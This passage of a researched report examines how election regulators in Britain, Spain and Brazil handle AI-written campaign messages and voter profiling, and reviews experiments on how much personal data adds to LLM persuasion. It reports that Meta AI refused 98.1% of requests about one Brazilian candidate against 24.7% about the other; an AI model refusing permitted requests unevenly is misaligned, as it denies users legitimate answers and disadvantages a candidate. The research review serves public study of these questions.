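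BeLeave then spent more than £675,000 with AggregateIQ. The Commission found that this was part of a common plan with Vote Leave, which should therefore have declared the spending as its own. This spending put Vote Leave almost £500,000 over its limit, according to Irish Legal News' *Pro-Brexit campaign fined £61,000 and referred to police over electoral law breaches*. Vote Leave had also reported £234,501 of other spending incorrectly and had no invoices for £12,849.99 of it.

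The Commission would have had the same case if BeLeave had spent the money on billboards, because the offense did not depend on AggregateIQ's methods or on what it knew about the people who saw the advertisements.

The Commission built its case from documents and witnesses. Grimes gave several interviews, and three other people provided information, including the BeLeave whistleblower Shahmir Sanni and Christopher Wylie, who had exposed Cambridge Analytica (HuffPost UK's *Vote Leave*). The Commission said in a statement that Vote Leave "resisted our investigation from the start" (quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Caroline Morris discusses the Electoral Commision's investigation into Vote Leave campaign*). Vote Leave refused interviews, and the Commission had to use its legal powers to obtain evidence.

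The fine came two years after the vote and equaled about 9% of what BeLeave spent with AggregateIQ. The Commission also fined Grimes £20,000, but he later won his appeal (Pack, *Vote Leave campaign broke law finds Electoral Commission*). It referred the case to the police, who decided in 2020 to take no further action.

### Leave.EU

Two months before the Vote Leave decision, the Commission had fined Leave.EU, a rival pro-Brexit campaign, £70,000. Leave.EU had failed to declare at least £77,380 of spending, which put it at least 10% over its £700,000 limit. PoliticsHome's *Pro-Brexit Leave.EU group fined £70,000 for breaching referendum spending rules* reported that the Commission thought the true excess might have been considerably higher. The campaign had also misreported three loans and failed to provide invoices or receipts for 97 payments totaling £80,224.

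The Commission examined Cambridge Analytica's role only to determine whether Leave.EU had received services from the company that it should have declared. It found no paid work or donations, and concluded that the relationship had not gone beyond "initial scoping work" (Scottish Legal News' *Leave.EU fined £70k for breaching law during 2016 referendum*). The undeclared £77,380 is therefore not evidence of secret spending on psychographic targeting.

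The Information Commissioner's Office was responsible for examining what the two organizations might have done with voters' data, which it covered in its *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). The Electoral Commission enforces rules on donations, spending and reporting, none of which prohibit working out how someone will vote. Even if Cambridge Analytica had profiled every voter in Britain for Leave.EU, the Commission could have acted only on breaches of those rules.

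### The Commission's present powers

In 2018 the Commission could fine a campaign at most £20,000 for each offense. In July 2025 the government proposed raising the maximum to £500,000. A larger fine would make it harder for a rich campaign to treat fines as a routine expense, but it would not give the Commission power over profiling.

Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital imprints, which give the name and address of the person or organization responsible for campaign material. The duty covers paid political advertisements from anyone and some unpaid material from parties, candidates and other campaigners. Readers would have learned from an imprint that BeLeave was behind an advertisement, but not that Vote Leave had funded it or why Facebook had shown it to them.

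The center-right campaign named the party in the last line of its email to Anna, which might mostly satisfy this duty. The duty was designed for material that campaigners publish to the public or a section of it, so it is unclear whether it covers an email that a language model writes for one person.

Spending limits are even less likely to catch such a campaign. BeLeave's advertising cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, much of it for space on Facebook. A party that already has voters' email addresses can send each of them a different message for very little money, and may report all of its spending correctly.

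Spain's Central Electoral Board, a body of judges and professors, can act faster against material it can see. In March 2019 it ordered Quim Torra, the president of Catalonia, to remove yellow ribbons and pro-independence flags from public buildings before a general election. He missed the deadline, and the courts later barred him from office for disobedience. The Board's own fines are small, up to €1,000 for most breaches by private individuals, so much of its power comes from the criminal penalty for disobeying its orders. The ribbons were in public view, but if a campaign sends different promises to a thousand phones, the Board has to find them first. Spain's data-protection agency, not the Board, set the rules on profiling voters.

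### Brazil's rules on voters' data

The TSE runs Brazil's elections and tries election cases. It also writes detailed campaign rules, so it can respond to a new technology without waiting for Congress. The law requires it to issue these rules by March 5 of an election year. It first regulated AI in 2024, in *Resolução nº 23.732*. The resolution banned deepfakes, which the court defines as digitally made or altered audio or video that creates or changes a person's image or voice. It also required campaigns to label other AI-made images and sound.

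The 2024 rules also bar campaign chatbots and avatars from simulating a conversation with the candidate, according to MundoCoop, a Brazilian trade site. A campaign therefore can't use a virtual double of the candidate to canvass Anna, but it might be allowed to use a chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot.

Unlike Britain's Electoral Commission, the TSE also regulates profiling. *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024) explains that campaigns may not use sensitive data to build profiles for targeted election advertising without the person's specific and prominent consent. Brazilian data-protection law counts political opinion as sensitive. The consent rule also covers personal data that "could reveal" sensitive data, which seems to include both Anna's petition signature and the 80% estimate. *Direito eleitoral digital e provas digitais*, a course from the regional electoral court TRE-MT,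 adds that nobody may sell campaigns databases of telephone numbers or personal data, so the campaign could not lawfully have bought its file on local residents.

These rules are looser than the EU's Political Advertising Regulation in that a Brazilian voter can consent to political profiling for targeted advertisements. But an election court can enforce the Brazilian rules during the campaign.

### The 2026 ban on recommendations

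TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges adopted unanimously on March 2, goes further. Companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, even if the user asks. Their systems may not express opinions, recommend a vote or favor anyone "directly or indirectly". The judge who drafted the resolution, Nunes Marques, explained that the ban was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. Other new provisions deal with evidence and timing:

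- Nobody may publish or repost new AI-made content using the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label.
- Platforms share liability if they do not immediately remove unlabeled or prohibited AI content.
- If proving digital manipulation would be excessively difficult for the complainant, a judge may make the publisher prove that the content is lawful.
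- Platforms must write compliance plans with measurable targets. A platform that wants to sell election advertising cannot register to do so without one.

The ban on recommendations applies whether or not an assistant uses personal data. It therefore covers a general assistant that favors a candidate in its answers to everyone, a case that European data-protection law barely addresses. It also applies when a voter asks for help, so it would rule out much of what the Dutch authority tested in 2025. But because the ban protects candidates and parties from unequal treatment, it may not cover an assistant that argues against rent caps without mentioning an election, even if only one party supports rent caps.

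The rules have other gaps. Messages that individuals send privately with the recipient's consent are exempt from the advertising rules, so a volunteer could ask a model to write a personal appeal and send it to a friend. The labeling requirement covers AI-made images and sound, so a text-only email probably needs no label. If a person runs an open model on her own computer, the court has no provider to punish.

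In a companion resolution, the TSE (2026) classed the use of AI content that breaks election rules as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as an abuse of power. One of its judges warned that AI abuses could cost politicians their seats, and said that spreading campaign material with bots was prohibited even if the material was true (TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026)).

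### The October 2026 election

By October 1, 2026, three days before the first round, Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital advertising, compared with about 3,400 at the same point in 2022. *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (Spagnuolo, 2026) found that such cases made up 11.4% of all election cases, up from 4.1%. Most concerned irregular advertising online, including on social media. The figures count all complaints, including weak ones, and do not show how many involved AI or how many succeeded.

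The best-documented case involved Meta. The coalition backing President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused the company of restricting his content and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its lawyer also complained of advertisements paid for from abroad and of negative advertising made with AI, reported Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*. The court granted part of the request and gave Meta 17 instructions that applied until the end of the runoff. TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) sets them out. Among other things, Meta had to:

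- avoid reducing the reach of political content about either candidate, except where the law allowed it
- have people review restrictions on the candidates' advertising accounts
- finish investigating 255 accounts that the coalition considered fake
- check the AI labels on 1,204 posts
- make its assistant, Meta AI, treat requests about both candidates in the same way

The last instruction mattered because, according to Meta's own data, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before the company made corrections. A company might tell its assistant to refuse political questions to avoid violating a ban on favoring candidates, but unequal refusals can themselves disadvantage a candidate.

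On November 10, after the runoff, the judges unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million. The fine was R$500,000 a day for three days of noncompliance and R$1 million a day for six more. Meta had carried out some instructions fully, some late and some only in part. It had supplied information in a foreign language, in aggregate figures or as general assurances of equal treatment. About a fifth of the records in its report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. The judges did not find that Meta had meant to help either candidate. Such a finding would have required strong proof, which this fast procedure could not produce.

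The fine punished Meta for how it had responded to the court. None of the instructions in the judgment's summary restricted the use of voters' political opinions. The case therefore shows that an election court can demand changes to a chatbot during a campaign, but it does not test the Brazilian rule on profiling.

### Evidence when each voter sees something different

Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, point out that chatbot answers are private and personalized. This makes errors, bias and unequal treatment harder to notice than in a public advertisement. A single answer may look reasonable, and the recipient has nothing to compare it with.

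Suppose a party's model writes 10,000 different emails, of which 100 falsely claim that the rival candidate plans to close a hospital. If an election authority obtains 100 of the 10,000 at random, the probability that it has at least one of the false ones is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 emails, the probability rises to about 95%. But the people who forward emails to an authority are not a random sample. Supporters are less likely to complain, and a campaign that knows its recipients' politics can send the false claim mainly to people who will believe it.

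An election authority needs only one copy of a campaign email to prove that a claim in it is false or that a label is missing. To catch a party promising tenants a rent cap and landlords the opposite, the authority needs at least two emails and some information about who received them. Proving that the party used recipients' political opinions is harder still, because a language model can produce different emails from the same instructions. The authority would have to see the voter file and the campaign's instructions to the model, or run the campaign's system on invented voters who differ only in their politics.

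| Power | What it could catch | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | An AI campaign expensive enough to exceed the limit | Invoices, and proof of any joint plan |
| Imprints and AI labels | Material that hides its source or its use of AI | One copy of the message |
| Removal of false content | False claims that come to the authority's attention | One copy, and proof that the claim is false |
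| Brazil's ban on AI recommendations | A chatbot that favors a candidate | Repeated test questions, or the company's records |
| Brazil's consent rule for profiling | Tailoring based on political opinions | The voter file, and the instructions to the model |

The ban on recommendations is the easiest of the Brazilian rules to check from outside, because anyone can question a public chatbot. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) tested AI systems with the question "who should I vote for?" in March, before the ban, and again in May. A small number of questions can also reveal large differences. An auditor who asked Meta AI 100 questions about each candidate would have had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, far smaller than the 73-point gap between the candidates. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to what it remembers about a user would take much longer to test.

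Only the consent rule deals with the profile itself, and an authority will rarely be able to enforce it without the campaign's records. Brazil's power to reverse the burden of proof helps little here because it concerns synthetic content and how it was made. A party could show that a text was accurate without revealing why it sent that text to Anna.

The daily fines in the Meta case are more useful, because a court can attach them to a demand for records. But Meta gave the judges incomplete information with R$1 million a day at stake. The judges were using a procedure that does not allow expert evidence, so they had to rely on documents in the case file, many of them from Meta. A court investigating a personalized campaign would have the same difficulty unless it could bring in technical experts before the vote. The 2026 rules let electoral courts make agreements with universities to provide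 specialists in AI and digital evidence, which would help in slower proceedings.

### Fast removal and lawful speech

The powers that let the TSE act before a vote can also suppress lawful speech. If platforms are liable for failing to remove prohibited content immediately, deleting a doubtful post is safer for them than defending it. They must also remove posts "substantially equivalent" to ones the court has already banned, without waiting for a new order. Software might mistake a journalist's report about a false video for the video itself.

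Boselli and colleagues, who work for the free-expression group ARTIGO 19 and two Brazilian research organizations, support the ban on AI recommendations but worry about the reversed burden of proof. A campaign could claim that a genuine, damaging video of its candidate was made with AI and force an opponent to prove otherwise. Someone who filmed the video on a phone, or only reposted it, may have no technical records. They also note that the courts have not settled what a deepfake is. On a literal reading, the deepfake ban would cover any artificial image or voice, even one that depicts a fictional person or deceives nobody, including much satire.

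In his vote on March 2, Nunes Marques had already said the new rules were not a package of measures to threaten and punish people in politics. He pointed to provisions that let campaigners hand out material in streets and squares and let people express political views spontaneously in universities, schools and community settings, where algorithms have no influence. For certain kinds of prohibited content, the resolution also requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal, and users can ask a court to restore it. The resolution allows a court to order an account deleted only in proceedings where the owner can mount a defense. The electoral court has also opened a public collection of its disinformation rulings, announced in TSE (2026), which makes it easier to check whether judges treat similar posts alike.

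These safeguards work better against a pattern of bad decisions than against one mistake shortly before a vote. If a platform deletes a true post on the Friday before an election and a court restores it on Tuesday, voters have already voted. The person asking for restoration must also show that the post was lawful, which raises the burden-of-proof problem again.

The Meta instructions carried less of this risk because most of them required equal treatment, corrections or information. Demands for a campaign's records are also safer for speech than removal orders, because a mistaken demand doesn't delete anything voters could have read. But they do harm privacy, because the court would obtain the file on Anna's politics that the campaign should not have compiled.

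## How much tailoring adds to a written message

Taking away a campaign's voter file protects voters from persuasion only to the extent that tailored emails work better than one good email sent to everyone. Most experiments on advertisements and short texts have found a small difference, and several have found none.

### The baseline for political advertising

Ordinary campaign advertisements change few minds. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans between March and November of that year. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale in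 the intended direction. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that chance alone could explain.

A small average could hide large effects that cancel out. If an advertisement won over tenants and put off homeowners, a campaign that could tell them apart could gain a lot by showing it only to tenants. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found little evidence of them. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and people in closely contested states responded much like people elsewhere. The main exception was among Democrats, whose ratings moved by 0.11 in response to advertisements for their own side and hardly at all in response to Republican ones. Republicans showed no such pattern.

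The evidence for uniform effects is also somewhat weaker than it first looked. A statistical test on groups divided by party and state found real variation in candidate ratings. The test found none for vote intentions, but *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects its p-value from 0.96 to 0.096, which is much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiments also left out personality and moral values. Still, they give a campaign little reason to expect that matching the message to the voter will make a weak advertisement strong.

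### When matching messages to people can help

Tailoring doesn't pay just because some people are easier to persuade than others. The best message has to differ between groups. Suppose the center-right campaign has two emails, and half of its recipients are tenants like Anna and half are homeowners. The invented figures show how many points of support each email gains:

| | Email about rents | Email about property tax |
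|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 6 | 2 |
| Homeowners | 3 | 5 |

If everyone gets the rents email, the average gain is (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 points. If each group gets the email that suits it, the average is (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5, so tailoring adds one point. If homeowners instead gained 4 points from the rents email and 3 from the tax email, the rents email would be best for both groups and tailoring would add nothing, even though tenants would still respond to it more strongly than homeowners.

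Finding a better message for everyone may be worth more than tailoring. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, a doctoral thesis based on large online experiments, Hewitt (2022) found that one message can be many times more effective than another with the same goal. Attempts to match a message's moral language to particular groups had mixed results across issues. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* examined 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences between them. A campaign that tailors its messages would therefore find it hard to outperform one that tests its messages first.

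### Choosing an advertisement for each person

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared tailoring with a tested message of this kind, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News' *Study* describes how they did it:

1. They showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. One policy was the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other was universal basic income.
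2. They trained a machine-learning model on the responses, so that it could predict which video would work best on people with given traits.
3. They recruited more than 5,000 new participants and randomly assigned them to the video the model chose for them, the video that had done best overall, a random video, or the basic information.
4. They varied how many traits the model could use, from one to four.

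Choosing each viewer's video by a single trait was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best video, and using further traits added nothing. The advantage differed greatly between the two policies. On immigration, the chosen videos were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, so the benefit on basic income was much smaller.

In a second experiment, the researchers let the model choose which issue to raise with each person. This did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement on the same issue, though it clearly beat untested advertising. A campaign in that position would get most of the benefit from testing and could skip the profiles.

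An earlier experiment, *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021), compared tailored advertisements with randomly chosen ones, which is an easier standard to meet. It used a model to choose among five advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 election and found no significant average advantage, although there was some effect in particular groups.

Real campaigns would also struggle to train such a model. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether someone bought a product after seeing an advertisement, while campaigns rarely get reliable information about how people voted.

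### Whether party preference is the trait that matters

MIT News gives party affiliation as its example of a single trait. If knowing a person's party accounts for most of the gain from tailoring, political opinion is the most valuable item in the campaign's file, and Article 9 of the GDPR protects the right data. Anna's magazines and petition would then matter mainly as evidence for the 80% estimate. Limits on the amount of data would also do little, because one accurate entry for party would be enough.

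But party was only one of the traits that Tappin and colleagues used, and Gilbert + Tobin lists age and gender beside it. If age works about as well, a campaign that loses access to political opinions can switch to dates of birth, which Article 9 does not cover. In the EU it would still need consent to use them for targeting political advertisements online, but a ban that covered only political opinions would do little to weaken its messages. The pattern among Democrats in 2016 is some evidence that party works better than other traits. In a later experiment with ten traits, including party, no trait worked better than the others.

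### Messages that a language model writes

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished videos and had evidence of how people responded to each. A language model that writes Anna an email has to predict what will appeal to her from a list of her traits, without such evidence.

In the ten-trait experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested how good those guesses were. They recruited 8,587 Americans, who reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their real traits. Others read one based on traits they did not have, or a generic message written without personal data. A control group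 read nothing.

The generic messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points on average, the matched ones by 4.83 and the mismatched ones by 3.12. The matched messages raised support significantly less than the generic ones on NATO and on sanctions against China. On digital privacy they raised it slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and the mismatched messages did as well as the matched ones. Each extra trait added only 0.13 points, which was not significant either.

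The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from tailoring. Calculating back from the reported p-value gives a range for the average difference between matched and generic messages, from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to everyone, or that GPT-4's representation of the target groups may have been poor or stereotyped.

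Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They studied openness to experience, the personality trait of seeking out the new and unfamiliar. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real political advertisements from Facebook on a five-point scale. In two more studies, about 800 participants each rated versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people with high or low openness. The researchers scored each participant and each advertisement for openness and measured the distance between the two scores in standard deviations.

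For the real advertisements, ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points with each extra standard deviation of that distance. They fell by 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they become substantial when software can produce the advertisements automatically.

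Matz and colleagues (2024) also found that ChatGPT's messages had significantly more influence when it tailored them to people's psychological profiles, according to the summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). Their four studies had 1,788 participants and covered subjects such as exercise, environmental protection and donations to charity. They included political texts that argued for climate action by appealing to different moral values, such as fairness or loyalty. The studies did not test whether tailored messages could persuade people to support a party they oppose.

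### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the tailored message with. The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts contains all three comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Matched and mismatched | 4.83 − 3.12 = 1.71 | The value of a correct profile over a wrong one |
| Matched and generic | 4.83 − 6.20 = −1.37 | The value of a correct profile over none |
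| Generic and mismatched | 6.20 − 3.12 = 3.08 | The cost of a wrong profile |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Without the generic message, the same data would have suggested that matching makes a message 55% more persuasive. Without the mismatched message, they would have suggested that tailoring makes a message 22% less persuasive.

Simchon and colleagues related ratings to how well or badly each advertisement fitted its reader, which is close to comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones. Their result can be correct even if a generic advertisement would have done just as well as a matched one. For data-protection law, the relevant comparison is between a tailored message and a generic one, because a campaign that loses a recipient's profile will send them the generic email.

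Wrong profiles matter in practice, because campaigns rely on inference. The tool that classified 80% of voters correctly still produced a list of Greens on which 37% of people were not Greens. If the matched and mismatched effects that Hackenburg and Margetts found applied to such a list, its average would be

0.63 × 4.83 + 0.37 × 3.12 ≈ 4.2 points

That is two points below the generic message. The calculation is rough, since the mismatched messages could get up to nine traits wrong, not just party. But it suggests that studies in which participants report their own traits overstate how much tailoring adds.

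The studies also measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts compared people's support for a policy with the control group's. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to whether it changed their minds. They cite a meta-analysis that put the correlation between such ratings and attitudes or intentions at 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match.

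Researchers on the two sides disagree less than it seems from their headlines. Teeny and Matz warned against reading the GPT-4 result as proof that AI cannot improve personalized persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that nobody had claimed this. They repeated that they had tested one model with one style of prompt, and that their finding might be a lower bound.

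### Advertisements and appeals since 2025

Newer studies have not found the large advantage for tailoring that this exchange left possible. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which AI messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. They found no evidence that tailored messages persuaded readers more than a single generic message did.

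*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than others. Across three studies, pop-up warnings that an advertisement might be microtargeted did not remove this advantage. Where such an advantage exists, the EU requirement to tell people how a campaign selected them may therefore inform them but do little to protect them.

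In commercial advertising, language models seem to gain more from general persuasive technique than from fitting advertisements to personality. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first asked 400 people to compare AI and human advertisements written for particular personality traits, and preferences split almost evenly. They then asked 800 people to compare advertisements built on general principles, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and people preferred the AI version in 59.1% of cases. Because the study compared AI with human writers, it did not isolate how much a personality profile adds, and it measured preference rather than persuasion.

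The best recent evidence of a benefit comes from requests for money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, who read short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, political ideology and religiosity, or tailored to a different sort of person. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it away. The first experiment showed a penalty for false personalization, and the second showed a gain from personalization. A donation is firmer evidence than a rating, but ten cents is a small sum. Because the tailored posts used all four traits at once, the results can't show whether political ideology contributed.

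Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive questions, including statehood for Puerto Rico and a ban on fossil fuels. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each person's profile, but they changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. A much smaller model became more persuasive after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments. All the model-written texts were personalized, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tailoring, but it does show that a personalized text can still fail to persuade.

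The later studies largely agree with the earlier ones. Tailoring helps in some settings, makes no difference in others, and carries a real risk when it is based on a wrong guess about the reader. All of these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. A current model may understand groups of voters better than GPT-4 did, but it can also write a better generic email, so tailoring may not add more than it did before.

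### Small gains across millions of voters

Simchon and colleagues estimated that for every 100,000 people who see a political message fitted to their personality, 2,490 more would be persuaded. Elections are often decided by smaller margins. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the message above the middle of the scale, and someone might find an email from the center-right quite persuasive and still vote Green.

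A calculation based on vote intentions gives a smaller number. Suppose a million people vote in Anna's city and 300,000 of them read the campaign's email. Assume that a generic email has the effect Coppock and colleagues estimated for one advertisement, 0.7 percentage points, and that tailoring increases it by the 70% that Tappin and colleagues found:

- The generic email wins 300,000 × 0.007 = 2,100 votes.
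- The tailored email wins 2,100 × 1.7 = 3,570 votes.
- Tailoring therefore adds 1,470 votes, or about 0.15% of the total.

If all 1,470 came from the main rival, the gap between the two would change by 2,940 votes, or 0.29 percentage points. That could decide a very close election. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third in Romania in 2024, though in a much larger electorate. The objection is therefore right in principle, and a regulator can't dismiss an effect just because it is small.

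However, these assumptions favor tailoring. The true figure may be zero rather than 0.7 points, and the 70% was measured on support for policies, which is easier to change than a vote. At the ratio Hackenburg and Margetts found between matched and generic messages, tailoring would lose the campaign about 460 votes. Rivals can also tailor their emails, which would cancel part of any gain.

Repetition could make the numbers much larger. If the campaign sent ten emails and their effects added up in full, tailoring would bring in 14,700 votes. Coppock and colleagues could not test whether effects add up, because they measured only one or two extra advertisements in a campaign that ran hundreds of thousands. They also cite earlier research in which the effects of advertising faded quickly.

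Sending the generic email to ten times as many readers would win 21,000 votes on the same assumption, and no limit on political data would prevent this. Even if tailoring adds 70%, removing the profile would lose the campaign 1,470 of 3,570 votes, or about 41% of the effect, however many people it reached. The campaign could make up the loss by reaching 210,000 more readers with the generic email, which is difficult in one city but easier in a national election.

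These figures all concern the wording of a message. Political data may be more useful for choosing who receives one, for example to get a campaign's own supporters to vote or to keep a rival's supporters at home. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a study from January 2026, linked targeted online advertisements that discouraged voting to lower turnout. Such a campaign needs to know whom to discourage, but it can send them all the same message.

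## How much tailoring adds in a conversation

A chatbot without a profile can still answer whatever Anna types, so a profile may add less in a conversation than in an email. Two prominent experiments mostly agree on how much personal data adds when both compare a chatbot that has the data with one that doesn't. Their results seem further apart when the first experiment's comparison is with human debaters, because GPT-4 was far more persuasive than they were once it had six facts about the person it was debating. In the second experiment, which was about 85 times as large, personal data added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

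### Debates with GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. The 30 topics included whether students should wear school uniforms, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a side. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose persuasive arguments.

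Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Human opponents without personal data were the reference group:

- With the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).
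- Without the data, GPT-4 raised them by 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%).
- Human opponents with the data lowered them by 15.7% (−42.2% to 23.0%).

Only the first result is statistically significant. It means that when GPT-4 with the data and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time.

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. To find the value of the data alone, one has to compare the two GPT-4 groups:

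1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

So the data raised the odds by about 49%. The original article reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). The change in p-value matters less than the width of the interval, which includes both a slight decrease in the odds and a doubling of them. Each GPT-4 group had only 150 debates.

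The human opponents were ordinary paid participants who had a few minutes to defend a position they might not hold. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an AI advantage over experts too, but comparing a chatbot with humans cannot show how much personal data add to its persuasiveness.

In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with the data, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. Defending a position seems to have strengthened their attachment to it, so the experiment partly measured how well an opponent could overcome that attachment. A voter who asks a chatbot about rents has not been told to defend a side.

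### Conversations with 19 models

Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with and without personal data directly. Their 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, some of whom took part in more than one of the three studies. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations, and in each they randomly varied whether the system had the data:

- **Prompting.** They added the participant's initial rating of the issue, from 0 to 100, and her written explanation of it to the model's instructions.
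- **Fine-tuning.** They trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The data included the rating, the explanation and nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in one's view and the importance of the issue.
- **Reward modeling.** At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. For half of the participants, this second model had the same personal data.

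Across all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without personalization moved opinion by 8.5 points. No method in any study added more than one point. A regulator who barred these chatbots from using personal data would therefore remove about 5% of their effect on opinion.

Other changes made a much larger difference:

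| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the system personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to an open model | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

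The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later post-training. In relative terms, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%.

Reward modeling can make small models much more persuasive. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An anonymous operator who wants a more persuasive chatbot would therefore gain more from training an open model than from collecting facts about the people it targets.

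Training the reward model did require political data, from 56,283 earlier conversations in which participants reported their opinions before and after. Article 9 could make it harder for a company to use its customers' political chats for this, but a developer can pay volunteers who give explicit consent, then use the model on people it knows nothing about.

### How far the designs explain the gap

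The two estimates are statistically compatible. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the invented airfield experiment, 0.43 points is about 0.017 standard deviations, which a common conversion turns into roughly 3% higher odds. This is well below the debates' estimate of 48.7% but inside its interval. The smaller experiment was too imprecise to tell a tiny benefit from a large one.

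If the benefit in the debates was real and large, their short format could explain it. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. With so little room, the choice of argument matters more, and a profile can help with that choice. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profiles changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because they found no meaningful difference in its writing style with and without them. The British conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a chatbot could try several arguments and drop those that failed.

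The debate participants were also randomly assigned a side to argue, so GPT-4 could learn little about their own views from their messages, and the profile was a better source. In the British experiments, people discussed their own views. The simplest form of personalization gave the model their rating and their reasons, which most people would reveal in their first reply anyway. Neither study varied these features, so both explanations remain guesses.

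*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* supports the larger experiment's finding on tailoring but not its finding on conversation. Argyle and colleagues found that neither tailored texts nor interactive chats had a clear advantage over a single generic message. One of their chatbots used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing their mind, and it had no significant effect on immigration views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Their result is more reliable because their samples were much larger, but conversation is only worth using if it is done well.

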